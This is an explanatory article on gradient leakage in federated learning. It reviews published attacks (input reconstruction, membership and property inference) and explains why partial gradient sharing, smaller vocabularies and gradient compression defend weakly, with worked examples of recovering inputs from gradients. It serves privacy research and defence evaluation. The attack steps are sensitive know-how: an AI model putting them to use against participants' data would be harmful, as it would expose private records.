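# Why selective gradient sharing, dimensionality reduction and dropout are weak defences against gradient leakage

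## What is shared in collaborative training and what it can reveal

Collaborative training lets several parties build one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party keeps its records on its own machines, computes how the shared model should change to fit those records better, and sends out only that change. Hospitals have used it on patient data, and companies have used it to train phone keyboards on what people type. The version with a central server is usually called federated learning, the name McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google gave it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

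The changes that the parties exchange depend on their data, and an observer can sometimes work back from the changes to the data. Researchers call this gradient leakage, after the gradient, the list of numbers that a party computes from its data during training. Three measures that add little overhead might limit it: sending only part of the gradient, reducing the dimension of the model's input or of the gradient, and dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) tried a version of each in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* and found that none effectively stopped their attacks.

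### One round of training

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a batch of examples. The gradient consists of the rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with a new batch.

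In training with synchronized gradients, a server sends the current parameters θ to all K participants. Each participant draws one batch from its own data, computes the gradient g on that batch and sends g back. The server waits for all the gradients and then computes

θ_new = θ − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then the next round begins. In several of their experiments Melis and colleagues ran 3,000 such rounds.

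That is a lot of traffic for a phone on a slow connection, and McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging to reduce it. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the model. Each one makes E passes over its own n examples in batches of size B, updating its copy of the model after every batch, and returns the finished copy. The server averages the copies, giving more weight to participants with more data. A participant with 600 examples, a batch size of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps (E·n/B) before it sends anything. If it makes a single pass with all its data in one batch, it takes only one step, and the method reduces to FedSGD.

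Under FedSGD the server receives the gradient itself, while under federated averaging it can subtract the model it sent from the model it got back, which gives the sum of many small local steps. Both are called updates. In their survey *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that reconstructing data becomes harder as the number of local steps grows, and they consider the threat limited in practice partly for this reason.

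### Who can observe the updates

The server's operator sees the most, because each participant's update arrives separately. Secure aggregation removes this advantage with a cryptographic protocol that lets the server recover only the sum of the updates.

A fellow participant sees less, but can still work out the combined update of all the others. He downloads the joint model in every round, so he can subtract the previous version from the current one and then remove his own contribution. With two participants, the result is the victim's update alone, and under synchronized gradients it comes from a single batch of the victim's data. With more participants, the attacker gets a sum over all the others, and under federated averaging each term in that sum already combines many local steps.

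In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) add eavesdroppers on the communication channel and the nodes of decentralized systems to the list. These systems have no server, and participants pass gradients to their neighbours. Any participant could therefore steal a neighbour's data, as Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) point out in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*.

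Most of the research assumes an honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the training protocol and only analyses the data he receives. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues allow such a server to store and process each user's updates separately, but not to alter the model's architecture to suit the attack or send out parameters other than those learned. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), most deployed federated systems rest on this assumption. A malicious server that tampers with the model can extract much more, but the participants may notice.

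Even an honest-but-curious attacker knows the model, because training requires the attacker to have it. The attacker may also hold auxiliary data, meaning records that resemble the victim's, such as a public collection of faces when the victim trains on faces.

An update is computed from the training data, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot contain more information than the data. McMahan and colleagues offered this as reassurance and expected updates to contain much less. But an update could contain a complete copy of a training example without exceeding this limit.

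### How an input ends up in the gradient

Such copies do occur, and the reason takes only a few lines of calculus. Consider a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. It takes a vector x of n numbers and produces a vector z of m numbers,

z = Wx + c,

where W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns and c is a list of m further parameters, the biases. Let δᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output zᵢ. This number is the error that training passes down to the layer from the layer above. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through zᵢ, and raising Wᵢⱼ by one unit raises zᵢ by xⱼ. The chain rule therefore gives

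∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ xⱼ,  and for the bias  ∂L/∂cᵢ = δᵢ.

The gradient of the whole weight matrix is δxᵀ, the error δ times the input x. Each row is the input multiplied by a single number, which is the matching entry of the bias gradient.

Suppose the input is (2, 5, 1) and the errors at three outputs are 0.1, 0 and −0.3. The rows of the weight gradient are then (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), (0, 0, 0) and (−0.6, −1.5, −0.3). An attacker can recover the input exactly by dividing the first row by 0.1 or the third row by −0.3, so one row with a non-zero error is enough. A layer with a thousand outputs may have hundreds of such rows, all scaled copies of the input.

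According to *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022), Phong, Aono and colleagues were the first to notice that this division recovers the input, in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017). Geiping and colleagues proved that it works wherever the layer sits in the network, provided at least one error is non-zero. The division recovers the input to that layer, which is the raw data if the layer is the first and otherwise a set of features that the earlier layers computed from the data. These features usually still contain some information about the data. Convolutional layers, the usual building block of image models, obey a related rule, in which the weight gradient is a convolution of the error with the layer's features.

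With b examples in the batch, the gradient is a sum of b such products,

δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_b x_bᵀ,

where x₁ to x_b are now whole inputs and δ₁ to δ_b the matching error vectors. (The loss is an average over the batch, and the factor 1/b goes into the errors.) A row of the gradient is no longer a clean copy of anything. It is a mixture of the inputs, with weights that the attacker does not know. The mixture is still very restricted, though. Every row is a combination of the same b vectors, so the gradient has rank at most b, as *SPEAR* (2024) sets out in its first theorem. Take a layer with 3,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Its weight gradient has three million entries, but if it comes from 20 examples, about 80,000 numbers determine all of them.

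Low rank alone does not separate the examples. Linear algebra can split the gradient into two factors, and the true inputs equal one of those factors multiplied by an unknown b-by-b matrix, where b is the batch size. *SPEAR* finds that matrix using ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. When ReLU sets a neuron's output to zero for some example, the error there is also zero, so that example contributes nothing to the neuron's row of the gradient. The pattern of zeros is enough to recover batches of up to about 25 images exactly.

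A neuron that responds to only one example in the batch is even easier to exploit, because its row is an unmixed copy of that example and the simple division works again. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, start from such neurons. They recover one example and subtract its contribution from all the other rows, which leaves more neurons with a single example each, and then repeat the process through the batch. From one round of FedSGD, with an honest-but-curious server, they recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in batches of up to 128. Their method requires the network to begin with a fully connected layer, and image classifiers rarely do. For networks that don't, an attacker has to search numerically for images whose gradient matches the observed one.

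### Which words were in the batch

The gradient of a text model can directly reveal words that the victim used. The model's first layer is an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, and the model replaces each input word with its row. Looking up a row is equivalent to multiplying the table by a vector that has a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. The rule of error times input therefore applies here too, and the gradient is zero in the row of every word that is not in the batch. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words and a batch that contains 300 different ones, at least 4,700 rows of the embedding gradient are zero, and any non-zero row corresponds to a word in the batch.

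An attacker can read the words used in training from the update without any calculation. The attacker does not learn their order, which is why Zhu and colleagues call the leak "shallow", and cannot tell whose words they are if the update combines several participants. McMahan and colleagues mentioned a version of the problem in a 2016 footnote, for simple models that take word counts as input, and expected dense image models to be harder to attack.

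### Three kinds of leakage

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. For text, Melis and colleagues collect the set of words with non-zero gradients in each round and check whether any one set contains all the words in the record. If the training data come from patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals information about their health.

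Property inference targets facts that are not needed for the model's task. In one example from the same work, a classifier predicts gender from photographs, and the attacker wants to know whether the people in a participant's photos wear glasses. The attacker uses auxiliary data to train a second classifier that recognises this property from gradients.

Gradient inversion goes furthest and reconstructs the training images or sentences themselves.

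A defence can block one of these attacks but not another, partly because they require very different amounts of information. An attacker reconstructing a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has to get most of its 3,072 values roughly right. Inferring whether a batch has a certain property requires only a yes or no answer, and a weak statistical trace across many entries of the gradient may be enough to provide it.

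Larger batches hinder some attacks but can help others. When Melis and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 512 on a set of health-care reviews, the share of their membership test's "yes" answers that were correct fell from 92 to 62 percent, because a larger batch contains more words and is more likely to include every word of a review that isn't in it. Zhu and colleagues also needed more iterations to invert gradients from larger batches. But Li and colleagues found that property inference improved with larger batches. All the examples in each of their batches shared the property, so averaging strengthened the common signal and cancelled out the differences between individual examples. The result depends on that condition, which is plausible when each participant's data are alike in the relevant respect (one hospital's patients, one author's reviews).

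Differential privacy is a mathematical bound on how much a change in the data can affect what a participant releases. If the bound applies to single records, it limits membership inference by definition, but it does not prevent inference of a property that a whole group of records shares.

### How researchers score the attacks

Researchers usually report property inference results as AUC. This is the probability that the attacker's classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen batch with the property than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Melis and colleagues' membership test returns only yes or no, and they report its precision, the fraction of "yes" answers that are right.

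Two common measures compare a reconstructed image with the original. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between their pixels, and lower is better. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Zhu and colleagues achieved errors below 0.03, while an earlier method's errors exceeded 0.2. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when the images are identical.

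### Seeing less and learning less

All three measures are based on the intuition that an attacker learns less from seeing less of the gradient. Selective sharing withholds some of the gradient's entries. Dimensionality reduction either shrinks the vocabulary, which removes rows from the embedding table, or projects the gradient to fewer numbers. Dropout switches off some neurons in each step, so the weights that feed them get a gradient of zero. Melis and colleagues give this reason for expecting both selective sharing and dropout to help, writing that the adversary "observes fewer gradients".

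Sharing only part of a gradient may limit what some attacks reveal, but it does not necessarily limit them all. In a fully connected layer, with one example in the batch, an attacker who sees only one of a thousand gradient rows can still recover the whole input, as long as that row's error is not zero. Withholding entries therefore reduces what an attacker learns only if those entries held information that the attacker cannot get from the rest.

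## Sharing only a fraction of the gradient

Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, proposed that participants share only a small part of the gradient. They had in mind medical institutions that cannot legally pool their records and would each train a worse model alone. Cryptographic protocols for joint computation existed but were slow, whereas sending a small selection of numbers adds almost no overhead. Shmatikov later worked on the attack too, co-writing the 2018 test with three others.

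### The 2015 proposal

Participants in this system train without waiting for one another. Each participant downloads the current parameters from a server, trains for one epoch (a full pass through their own data) and subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, which gives one difference per parameter. The participant uploads at most a chosen fraction of these differences, and the server adds the uploaded ones to its copy of the model.

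Shokri and Shmatikov tried two rules for choosing which entries to upload. Under "largest values", the participant uploads the entries with the largest absolute values until he reaches his quota. Under "random with threshold", he goes through the entries in random order and uploads those whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. This can leave him below his quota, which sometimes lowered accuracy. Under both rules, he also clips each value to a fixed range.

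Training can still work after such cuts because stochastic gradient descent updates each parameter separately, and in any step some parameters change far more than others. To measure the loss of accuracy, Shokri and Shmatikov first had a single learner apply only the largest gradient entries at each step, with one example per batch. The table gives the best test accuracy on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains house numbers from Google's street photographs. The last column is for a participant who trains alone on 1 percent of the data.

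| Data and network | All entries | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 93.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.1% | 98.0% | 97.1% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 93.0% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 74.8% | 81.8% |
| SVHN, fully connected | 84.8% | 83.9% | 78.3% | 65.4% | 51.4% |

Updating a tenth of the entries never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and it slightly improved the convolutional network on SVHN, which the paper attributes to less overfitting. At 0.1 percent, the same network did worse than a participant training alone. Tests of the full system used 30, 90 and 150 participants, each holding 1 percent of the data. Sharing 1 percent of the entries beat training alone, and participants who took turns came close to the accuracy of training on pooled data.

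These experiments all measure accuracy, and Shokri and Shmatikov ran no attack on the system. They argued that it protects privacy because the records never leave the participant's machine, only a tiny fraction of the gradient does, and participants can withhold any gradient entry they consider sensitive.

### The noise and its price

They did not think sharing a small fraction of the gradient was enough by itself, because the values of the shared entries and the choice of which entries to share both depend on the data and could leak information about it. To protect both, they added noise using the sparse vector technique, a method from differential privacy. The participant picks an entry at random, adds noise to it, and compares it with a noisy threshold. If the entry passes, the participant uploads it with fresh noise. Eight ninths of the privacy budget goes to the comparison and the rest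 to the released value.

The budget is the number ε in the definition of differential privacy. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and f is the noisy procedure, then for every set of outputs O

Pr[f(D) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[f(D′) ∈ O].

With ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by at most about 10 percent. But Shokri and Shmatikov plotted accuracy against the budget *per uploaded entry*, and the budget for an epoch is that figure times the number of entries uploaded. Their convolutional network for MNIST has 105,506 parameters, so a participant who shares 10 percent uploads about 10,550 of them. At a budget of 1 per entry, ε is about 10,550 for each epoch, and the resulting bound of exp(10,550) is too large to limit anything in practice. Even at 0.001 per entry, the smallest value they plotted, ε is about 10.5 per epoch, so one record could change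 the probability by a factor of nearly 40,000. Melis and colleagues concluded that the approach offers little privacy because it needs such large values of ε to produce an accurate model.

### A filter in current software

The selection rule is still available in NVIDIA's federated learning toolkit. *Differential Privacy in FLARE*, a guide to the toolkit, lists a filter called PercentilePrivacy that implements the "largest values" rule and cites the 2015 paper. A companion filter, SVTPrivacy, adds noise using the sparse vector technique.

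With its default setting of 10, PercentilePrivacy zeroes the 10 percent of entries in the update that are smallest in absolute value and shares the other 90 percent. An operator who wants to share only 10 percent has to set the value to 90. Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust & King's College London's *Source code for flip.nvflare.components.custom_percentile_privacy* (2026) adapts the filter and has the same default. It pools the absolute values from all layers to find the cut-off, sets smaller entries to zero and clips the rest to between −0.01 and 0.01. It adds no noise, so it does not provide differential privacy, although NVIDIA describes its own version on a page about differential privacy. For the strongest protection of individual records, NVIDIA recommends a different method that adds noise during local training.

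### Early doubts

Two groups challenged Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 system in 2017. Phong and colleagues pointed out that an honest-but-curious server might learn about a participant's data from the uploaded gradients. Dividing the gradients of a first-layer neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias can recover the input, so the server needs the entries for only one neuron. In the fully connected network that Shokri and Shmatikov trained on MNIST, each image has 1,024 pixels and the first layer has 128 neurons. Each of these neurons has 1,024 weights and a bias, which together make up 0.7 percent of the network's 140,106 parameters. A participant who uploaded 1 percent of a gradient could therefore reveal a complete image if the upload included every entry for one of these neurons.

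This attack is exact only when the gradient comes from a single example. Melis and colleagues called that assumption "greatly simplified", and in the 2015 system an upload combined the changes from a whole epoch, or 600 images in the MNIST experiments. They also noted that Phong's group had tested the attack only on MNIST, where images of the same digit look alike, so it was unclear whether the attack could tell a training image from another image of the same digit. Phong and colleagues proposed that participants encrypt their gradients with a scheme that lets the server add them up without reading them, rather than trying to repair selective sharing.

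In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) attacked as a fellow participant, using the 2015 system's code. Their attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, accepts as real. The joint model serves as the discriminator. Suppose the victim has images of the digit 3 and the attacker has none. The attacker trains the generator until the joint model classifies its output as a 3, then labels these fakes as a new class and trains the joint model on them. The victim's next updates train the joint model to separate real 3s from the fakes, which gives the attacker more detail about what a 3 looks like.

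In a two-person experiment by Hitaj and colleagues, the victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. The attack generated digits with complete uploads and downloads, with 10 percent uploads, and with 10 percent in both directions. On a set of 400 face photographs of 40 people, the attacker obtained "considerably good reconstructions" of the target's face, but some images were noisier when the victim shared little. The researchers attributed this to the small dataset, on which low upload rates greatly reduced the joint model's accuracy. Adding very strong noise stopped the attack, but it also stopped the joint model from learning.

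They attributed the attack's success to the accuracy of the joint model, not to the values of the gradient. If so, selective sharing hinders this attack only to the extent that it makes the model less accurate. But for the same reason, the attack is weak evidence of how much a partial gradient reveals. Melis and colleagues objected that the generator produces typical members of a class, which resemble the training data only if all members of the class look alike. Their own GAN attack on a gender classifier produced a generic female face from which nobody could tell whose photographs the victim had used. The attack also relied on one participant owning all the data for the target class, and they knew of no deployment where that was the case.

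### The 2018 test

Melis and colleagues therefore turned to property inference, because a model can perform its task well without revealing facts unrelated to that task. They built what they call a batch property classifier to infer such facts.

The attacker is a participant who has two sets of auxiliary data, one with the property and one without. If he wants to know whether the reviews in a batch were written by people from a certain region, he needs reviews by other people from that region and reviews by people from elsewhere. In each round he receives the current model, like everyone else. He draws a batch from each set, computes the model's gradient on it, and stores the two gradients with the labels "property" and "no property". He must repeat this during training because the same text produces a different gradient once the parameters have changed.

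After enough rounds, the attacker has a labelled collection of gradients and can train an ordinary classifier on it. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, worked best with 50 trees. Attacks on the embedding layer used logistic regression instead. The attacker then subtracts his own contribution from each change in the joint model and feeds the remainder to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. If the property concerns the victim's whole dataset, such as who wrote it, he averages the scores over all rounds. Training the classifier took less than a minute on average on one workstation without a graphics card. The victim cannot notice the attack, because the attacker does all the extra work on his own machine.

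For selective sharing they used the CSI corpus, 1,412 reviews written by students in Belgium and the Netherlands. Two parties trained a model to tell positive reviews from negative ones, in batches of 12. The attacker tried to infer whether the authors came from Antwerp, what gender they were, and whether the reviews were truthful or deliberately deceptive. These are his AUC scores when the parties exchanged 10, 50 or 100 percent of each update:

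| Share of each update | Region (Antwerp) | Gender | Veracity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

About 66 percent of the reviews come from Antwerp and 80 percent are by women, so an attacker who always guessed the majority would often be right, but would have an AUC of only 0.5. Withholding nine tenths of the gradient entries reduced the attacker's advantage over 0.5 by about a fifth for region (from 0.43 to 0.34), a tenth for veracity and 7 percent for gender.

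Sharing only a tenth of the gradient entries weakened the attack somewhat. The attacker's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.84 for region and from 0.99 to 0.94 for veracity. This gives some protection to a participant who worries about a single guess on a single batch, but an attacker with an AUC of 0.84 still learns a good deal.

Melis and colleagues do not say how the parties chose the entries they shared, and they give no accuracy for the joint model at 10 percent. They tested one small text corpus with two parties, the most favourable number for the attacker. They also stopped at 10 percent, whereas Shokri and Shmatikov had gone down to 0.1 percent and still had a usable MNIST model. The results refute the idea that withholding most of a gradient is enough, but they do not show how well the attack works when participants share one entry in a hundred or a thousand.

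### Why a tenth of the entries is enough

Gradients contain redundant information, most clearly in the embedding layer, where non-zero entries reveal which words the victim used. The CSI model represents each word by 320 numbers, so a word in the batch normally produces 320 such entries, and the attacker needs to see only one of them. If the victim shares a random 10 percent of all entries, the chance that he withholds all 320 for a given word is 0.9³²⁰, or about 2 in a thousand trillion. If he shares 1 percent, the attacker still learns 96 percent of the words. That proportion falls substantially only when he shares 0.1 percent, which reduces it to about 27 percent.

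A list of the words in a batch can be enough for property inference. On a set of health-care reviews, Melis and colleagues used such lists to infer the doctor's specialty almost perfectly, because words like "pregnancy" and "ultrasound" indicated an obstetrician.

Their attacker also chose to discard much of the gradient, because a realistic model has too many parameters to serve as inputs to a random forest. He divided the gradient into blocks and kept only the largest value in each, a step known as max pooling. The "largest values" rule therefore removes small entries that the attack mostly doesn't use.

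Redundancy also matters for recovering the input itself. Take an input (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) to a fully connected layer with two neurons, whose errors are 0.5 and −1.0. The gradient has eight entries, six for the weights and two for the biases:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.20 | −0.90 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Suppose the victim shares half of the gradient, which is four entries. If these are the four entries of neuron 1, the attacker can recover the whole input by dividing the weight entries by 0.50. The four entries of neuron 2 would also reveal the whole input. If the victim instead shares the four largest entries by absolute size, −1.00, −0.90, 0.50 and 0.45, the attacker can recover only the second of the three input values. He gets it twice, from −0.90 / −1.00 = 0.9 and 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

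The example makes selective sharing look stronger than it is, because the layer is so small. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight entries, only the two complete rows reveal the whole input. With five entries, 32 of the 56 choices do. The attacker doesn't need the bias of every row he uses. If he knows from neuron 1 that the first input value is 0.2, he can work out from the entry −0.20 for neuron 2 that its error is −1.0, and then decode the rest of that row.

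In a layer with 128 neurons, each input value appears in 128 entries of the weight gradient. If the victim shares a random tenth of the entries, the chance that a given pixel appears in none of them is 0.9¹²⁸, or about one in 700,000. Even if half the neurons have zero error and contribute nothing, an image of 1,024 pixels would lose only about one pixel. This again assumes a single example. Larger batches mix the inputs, but the gradient of a big layer still has much redundancy. For example, a weight gradient with three million entries that comes from 20 examples depends on about 80,000 numbers, and a tenth of its entries is 300,000. Such a count shows only that the information may still be there. Extracting it takes an algorithm, and attacks on pruned gradients differ in how much they recover.

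#### What the selection gives away

The "largest values" rule keeps accuracy high because the largest entries contribute most to training. Shokri and Shmatikov explained that the parameters which compute the more important input features change the most. But an entry is large when both the error and the feature are large, so the rule tends to share the entries that reveal the most about the data. In the small example, it sent the most prominent input value twice. If a participant shared the least informative entries instead, the model would learn little.

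The choice of which entries to share also gives the attacker information, as Shokri and Shmatikov recognised. In the example, the smallest shared entry is 0.45, so the attacker knows that no withheld entry is larger than that in absolute size. Since neuron 2 has an error of −1.0, neither of the missing input values, which are actually 0.2 and 0.4, can exceed 0.45.

*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) measured this effect in a related setting, where a device runs part of a trained model on an image and sends only the largest of the resulting activations, the outputs of its neurons. An attacker with auxiliary data reconstructed images with an SSIM of 0.435 from the positions and values together, and 0.428 from the positions alone. Values placed at random positions gave 0.145, about the same as a control with no image-specific information. Complete activations gave 0.559,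 so sending only the largest did reduce leakage. The figures may not carry over to training gradients, since they come from the activations of a finished model. But they suggest that adding noise to the values while leaving the positions exact would protect very little, which is why the 2015 design also randomised the selection.

#### Many rounds

Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and a property of the victim's whole dataset influences all of them, so the attacker can make up for a weak signal by averaging. If his scores follow a bell curve with the same spread whether or not the dataset has the property, and the errors in different rounds are independent, averaging four updates raises an AUC of 0.84 to about 0.98. On the same assumptions, two or three updates with a tenth of the entries reveal as much as one complete update with an AUC of 0.93. The gain will be smaller in practice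 because the victim reuses his data, so real rounds are not independent.

More rounds also give the attacker more gradients for training a classifier. In a separate run on the CSI corpus with complete updates, Melis and colleagues inferred the gender of the texts' writers with an AUC of 0.98 after only two epochs, and the attack kept improving. A victim who shares a new random tenth of the entries each round also exposes different positions. After 20 rounds, the attacker has seen about 88 percent of the positions at least once, though at different stages of training.

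#### Hiding whole layers

Withholding can work better if participants choose what to withhold based on the attack they want to defend against. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who can see only some of a network's layers. Membership inference depended mostly on the later layers, while reconstruction relied heavily on the first ones. In one case, encrypting a single layer reduced membership leakage by a factor of 17.8, and training ran about four times faster than with the whole network encrypted.

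Encrypting a layer is a stronger measure than selective sharing because the layer stays encrypted throughout training, so the attacker sees neither its gradients nor its parameters. Under the 2015 scheme, the attacker can download the whole model and use it to simulate gradients for any property. Which layer to encrypt depends on the attack. If a participant encrypts only the last layer to hide who is in their data, this leaves the first layers exposed, and reconstruction relies on those.

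## Reducing the dimension of the input or of the gradient

"Dimensionality reduction" refers to two different defences. One restricts the inputs a model accepts, for example to the 5,000 most common words. The other compresses the gradient into fewer numbers before the participant sends it. Melis and colleagues tested only the first. Engineers compress gradients mainly to save bandwidth, but several groups have asked whether this also protects the data.

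### Recognising a record by its words

Restricting the vocabulary addresses the leak from the embedding layer, which Melis and colleagues exploit in their membership test. The attacker concludes that a record was used in training if all its words had non-zero gradients in the same round.

The "words" can be any items from a fixed list. In one experiment, they were places in New York City where users of FourSquare, a location-sharing app, had checked in. Each record listed the places one person had visited, and the joint model predicted that person's gender.

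The test finds every record that the victim trained on (perfect recall), because all of a record's places have non-zero gradients in any round whose batch includes it. The attacker's only mistake can be a false "yes", which happens when other people's records in a single batch cover every place on the list. As with the health-care reviews, larger batches make this more likely. On FourSquare, 99 percent of the "yes" answers were correct with 100 records per batch, 91 percent with 500, 76 percent with 1,000 and 62 percent with 2,000 (about a quarter of the victim's data).

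If the attacker tests equal numbers of members and non-members, he gets 50 percent precision by answering "yes" every time. A precision of 62 percent then means that he wrongly accepts about 61 percent of the non-members, while a precision of 99 percent means that he wrongly accepts 1 percent.

The attack is more reliable when the places are rare and the batches are small. If a non-member has visited five places, each of which attracts one user in a thousand independently of the others, a batch of 100 users contains a given place with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent, and contains all five about 8 times in a million. Over 3,000 rounds, the risk of wrongly identifying this person as a member is about 2 percent. A batch of 2,000 contains all five places 48 percent of the time, so a false identification is almost certain after a few rounds. If each place attracts one user in ten,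 even a batch of 100 nearly always contains all five.

### Results with smaller vocabularies

This suggests removing rare items as a defence. Melis and colleagues first considered training only on inputs that occur many times, but this would have eliminated most of the FourSquare data. They then tried a fixed vocabulary of common items, as Google did with 5,000 words for its phone keyboard. The joint model's task was to predict gender on FourSquare and to tell positive from negative reviews on the CSI corpus. The table shows its AUC on these tasks and the precision of the membership test.

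| Data | Vocabulary | Attack precision | Model AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourSquare | 30,000 places | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| FourSquare | 10,000 places | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| FourSquare | 3,000 places | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| FourSquare | 1,000 places | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| CSI | 4,000 words | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| CSI | 2,000 words | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| CSI | 1,000 words | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| CSI | 500 words | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On FourSquare, reducing the number of places made the model nearly useless before it stopped the attack. With 3,000 places, the model was already close to guessing, but the attack still had a precision of 0.65. With 1,000 places, neither the model nor the attack worked. The model was weak to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose. The attack's precision of 0.91 with the full list matches the earlier result for batches of 500, which suggests that this test used batches of that size. With batches of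 100, the attack's precision was 0.99, so the defence would have had a stronger attack to stop.

The CSI results are more favourable to the defence. Cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 1,000 lowered the model's AUC from 0.91 to 0.85 and barely affected the attack. Cutting it further to 500 reduced the attack's precision from 0.92 to 0.82 and lowered the AUC by only another 0.01. Someone who has already accepted the loss from a 1,000-word vocabulary would probably choose 500. The attacker still finds every member, because the batch contains all the words in a member's record that remain in the vocabulary. If he tests equal numbers of members and non-members, he mistakes about 22 percent of the non-members for members.

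### Why rare inputs matter to the model too

The FourSquare data contain 528,878 check-ins, so the 30,000 most popular places average at most about 18 each. Most places are far less popular than a railway station or an airport. Keeping only a short list of top places leaves out much of what people did, which makes some users' records very short and others identical.

Popular places reveal little about a visitor because all sorts of people go there. To predict gender, a model needs places that attract one gender much more than the other, such as a barber's shop or a nail salon, and many of these have few visitors each. Places with few visitors also help the attacker, because they narrow down whose record was in the batch. Sentiment analysis may have suffered less on CSI because many opinion words, such as "good" and "boring", are common.

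A smaller vocabulary probably protects less against property inference than against the inference Melis and colleagues included in their vocabulary test. Their attack to infer doctors' specialties needed only the 3,000 most frequent words in the health-care reviews, among them "knee" and "acne". With a vocabulary of the same size, the attack also recognised prolific reviewers with an AUC above 0.95 when only 30 percent of the reviews in a batch were theirs.

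A participant who fine-tunes an existing language model can avoid the leak from the embedding layer without giving up any words by keeping that layer fixed, so that it has no gradient to send. But the gradients of the other layers still depend on the text, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, reconstructed much of the text from these gradients.

### Projecting the gradient

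Compression can be applied to every layer and does not require the model to ignore any inputs. In a random projection, the participant multiplies the gradient g, a list of D numbers, by a random matrix R with D columns and only s rows. He sends the s numbers in Rg, and the server multiplies them by the transpose of R to get back a list of length D. The update is

θ_new = θ − η RᵀRg.

The server and participants draw R so that RᵀR equals the identity matrix on average, which makes the restored gradient correct on average too. They usually generate R from a shared random seed, so they don't have to transmit it.

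Feature hashing is one of the simplest projections. It assigns each gradient entry at random to one of s bins and adds up the entries in each bin. Take again the fully connected layer with input (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and errors 0.5 and −1.0. Its gradient has eight entries, and four bins with two entries each might give these sums:

- 0.10 + (−0.40) = −0.30
- 0.45 + (−0.20) = 0.25
- 0.20 + (−1.00) = −0.80
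- 0.50 + (−0.90) = −0.40

An attacker who knows the bins and the errors can solve for the unknown input values x₁, x₂ and x₃. The third sum is 0.5x₃ − 1.0 = −0.80, so x₃ is 0.4. The first sum, 0.5x₁ − x₃, then gives x₁ = 0.2, and the second, 0.5x₂ − x₁, gives x₂ = 0.9. The fourth sum confirms the result. By contrast, the four largest entries of this gradient revealed only one of the three input values. A projection mixes every entry into the message, so it can preserve more about the data than a selection of the same size.

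A real attacker does not know the errors in advance, but he knows the model and can compute the errors that any candidate input would produce. He can therefore search for an input that gives the right sums. Random projections are useful because they roughly preserve distances, and this also helps the attacker's search. If two gradients differ, their projections usually differ by a similar amount, so a poor candidate still matches poorly after the projection.

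### Low-rank compression

PowerSGD, another compression method, approximates a layer's gradient matrix by the product of two thin matrices, PQᵀ. For a layer with 3,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, P has 1,000 rows, Q has 3,000, and both have r columns. With r = 4, the participant sends 16,000 numbers instead of three million.

This compression may discard nothing, because the gradient of a fully connected layer has rank no greater than the batch size, and a product of rank r can therefore represent it exactly for batches of up to r examples. With a single example, PowerSGD multiplies the gradient δxᵀ by a starting vector q, which gives a multiple of δ, and scales the result to length 1. It then multiplies the transposed gradient by that vector, which gives a multiple of the input x. Unless q and x are at right angles, a participant who compresses this gradient without combining it with others'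 gradients sends a scaled copy of the input. With larger batches, the approximation loses information but keeps the strongest directions in the gradient.

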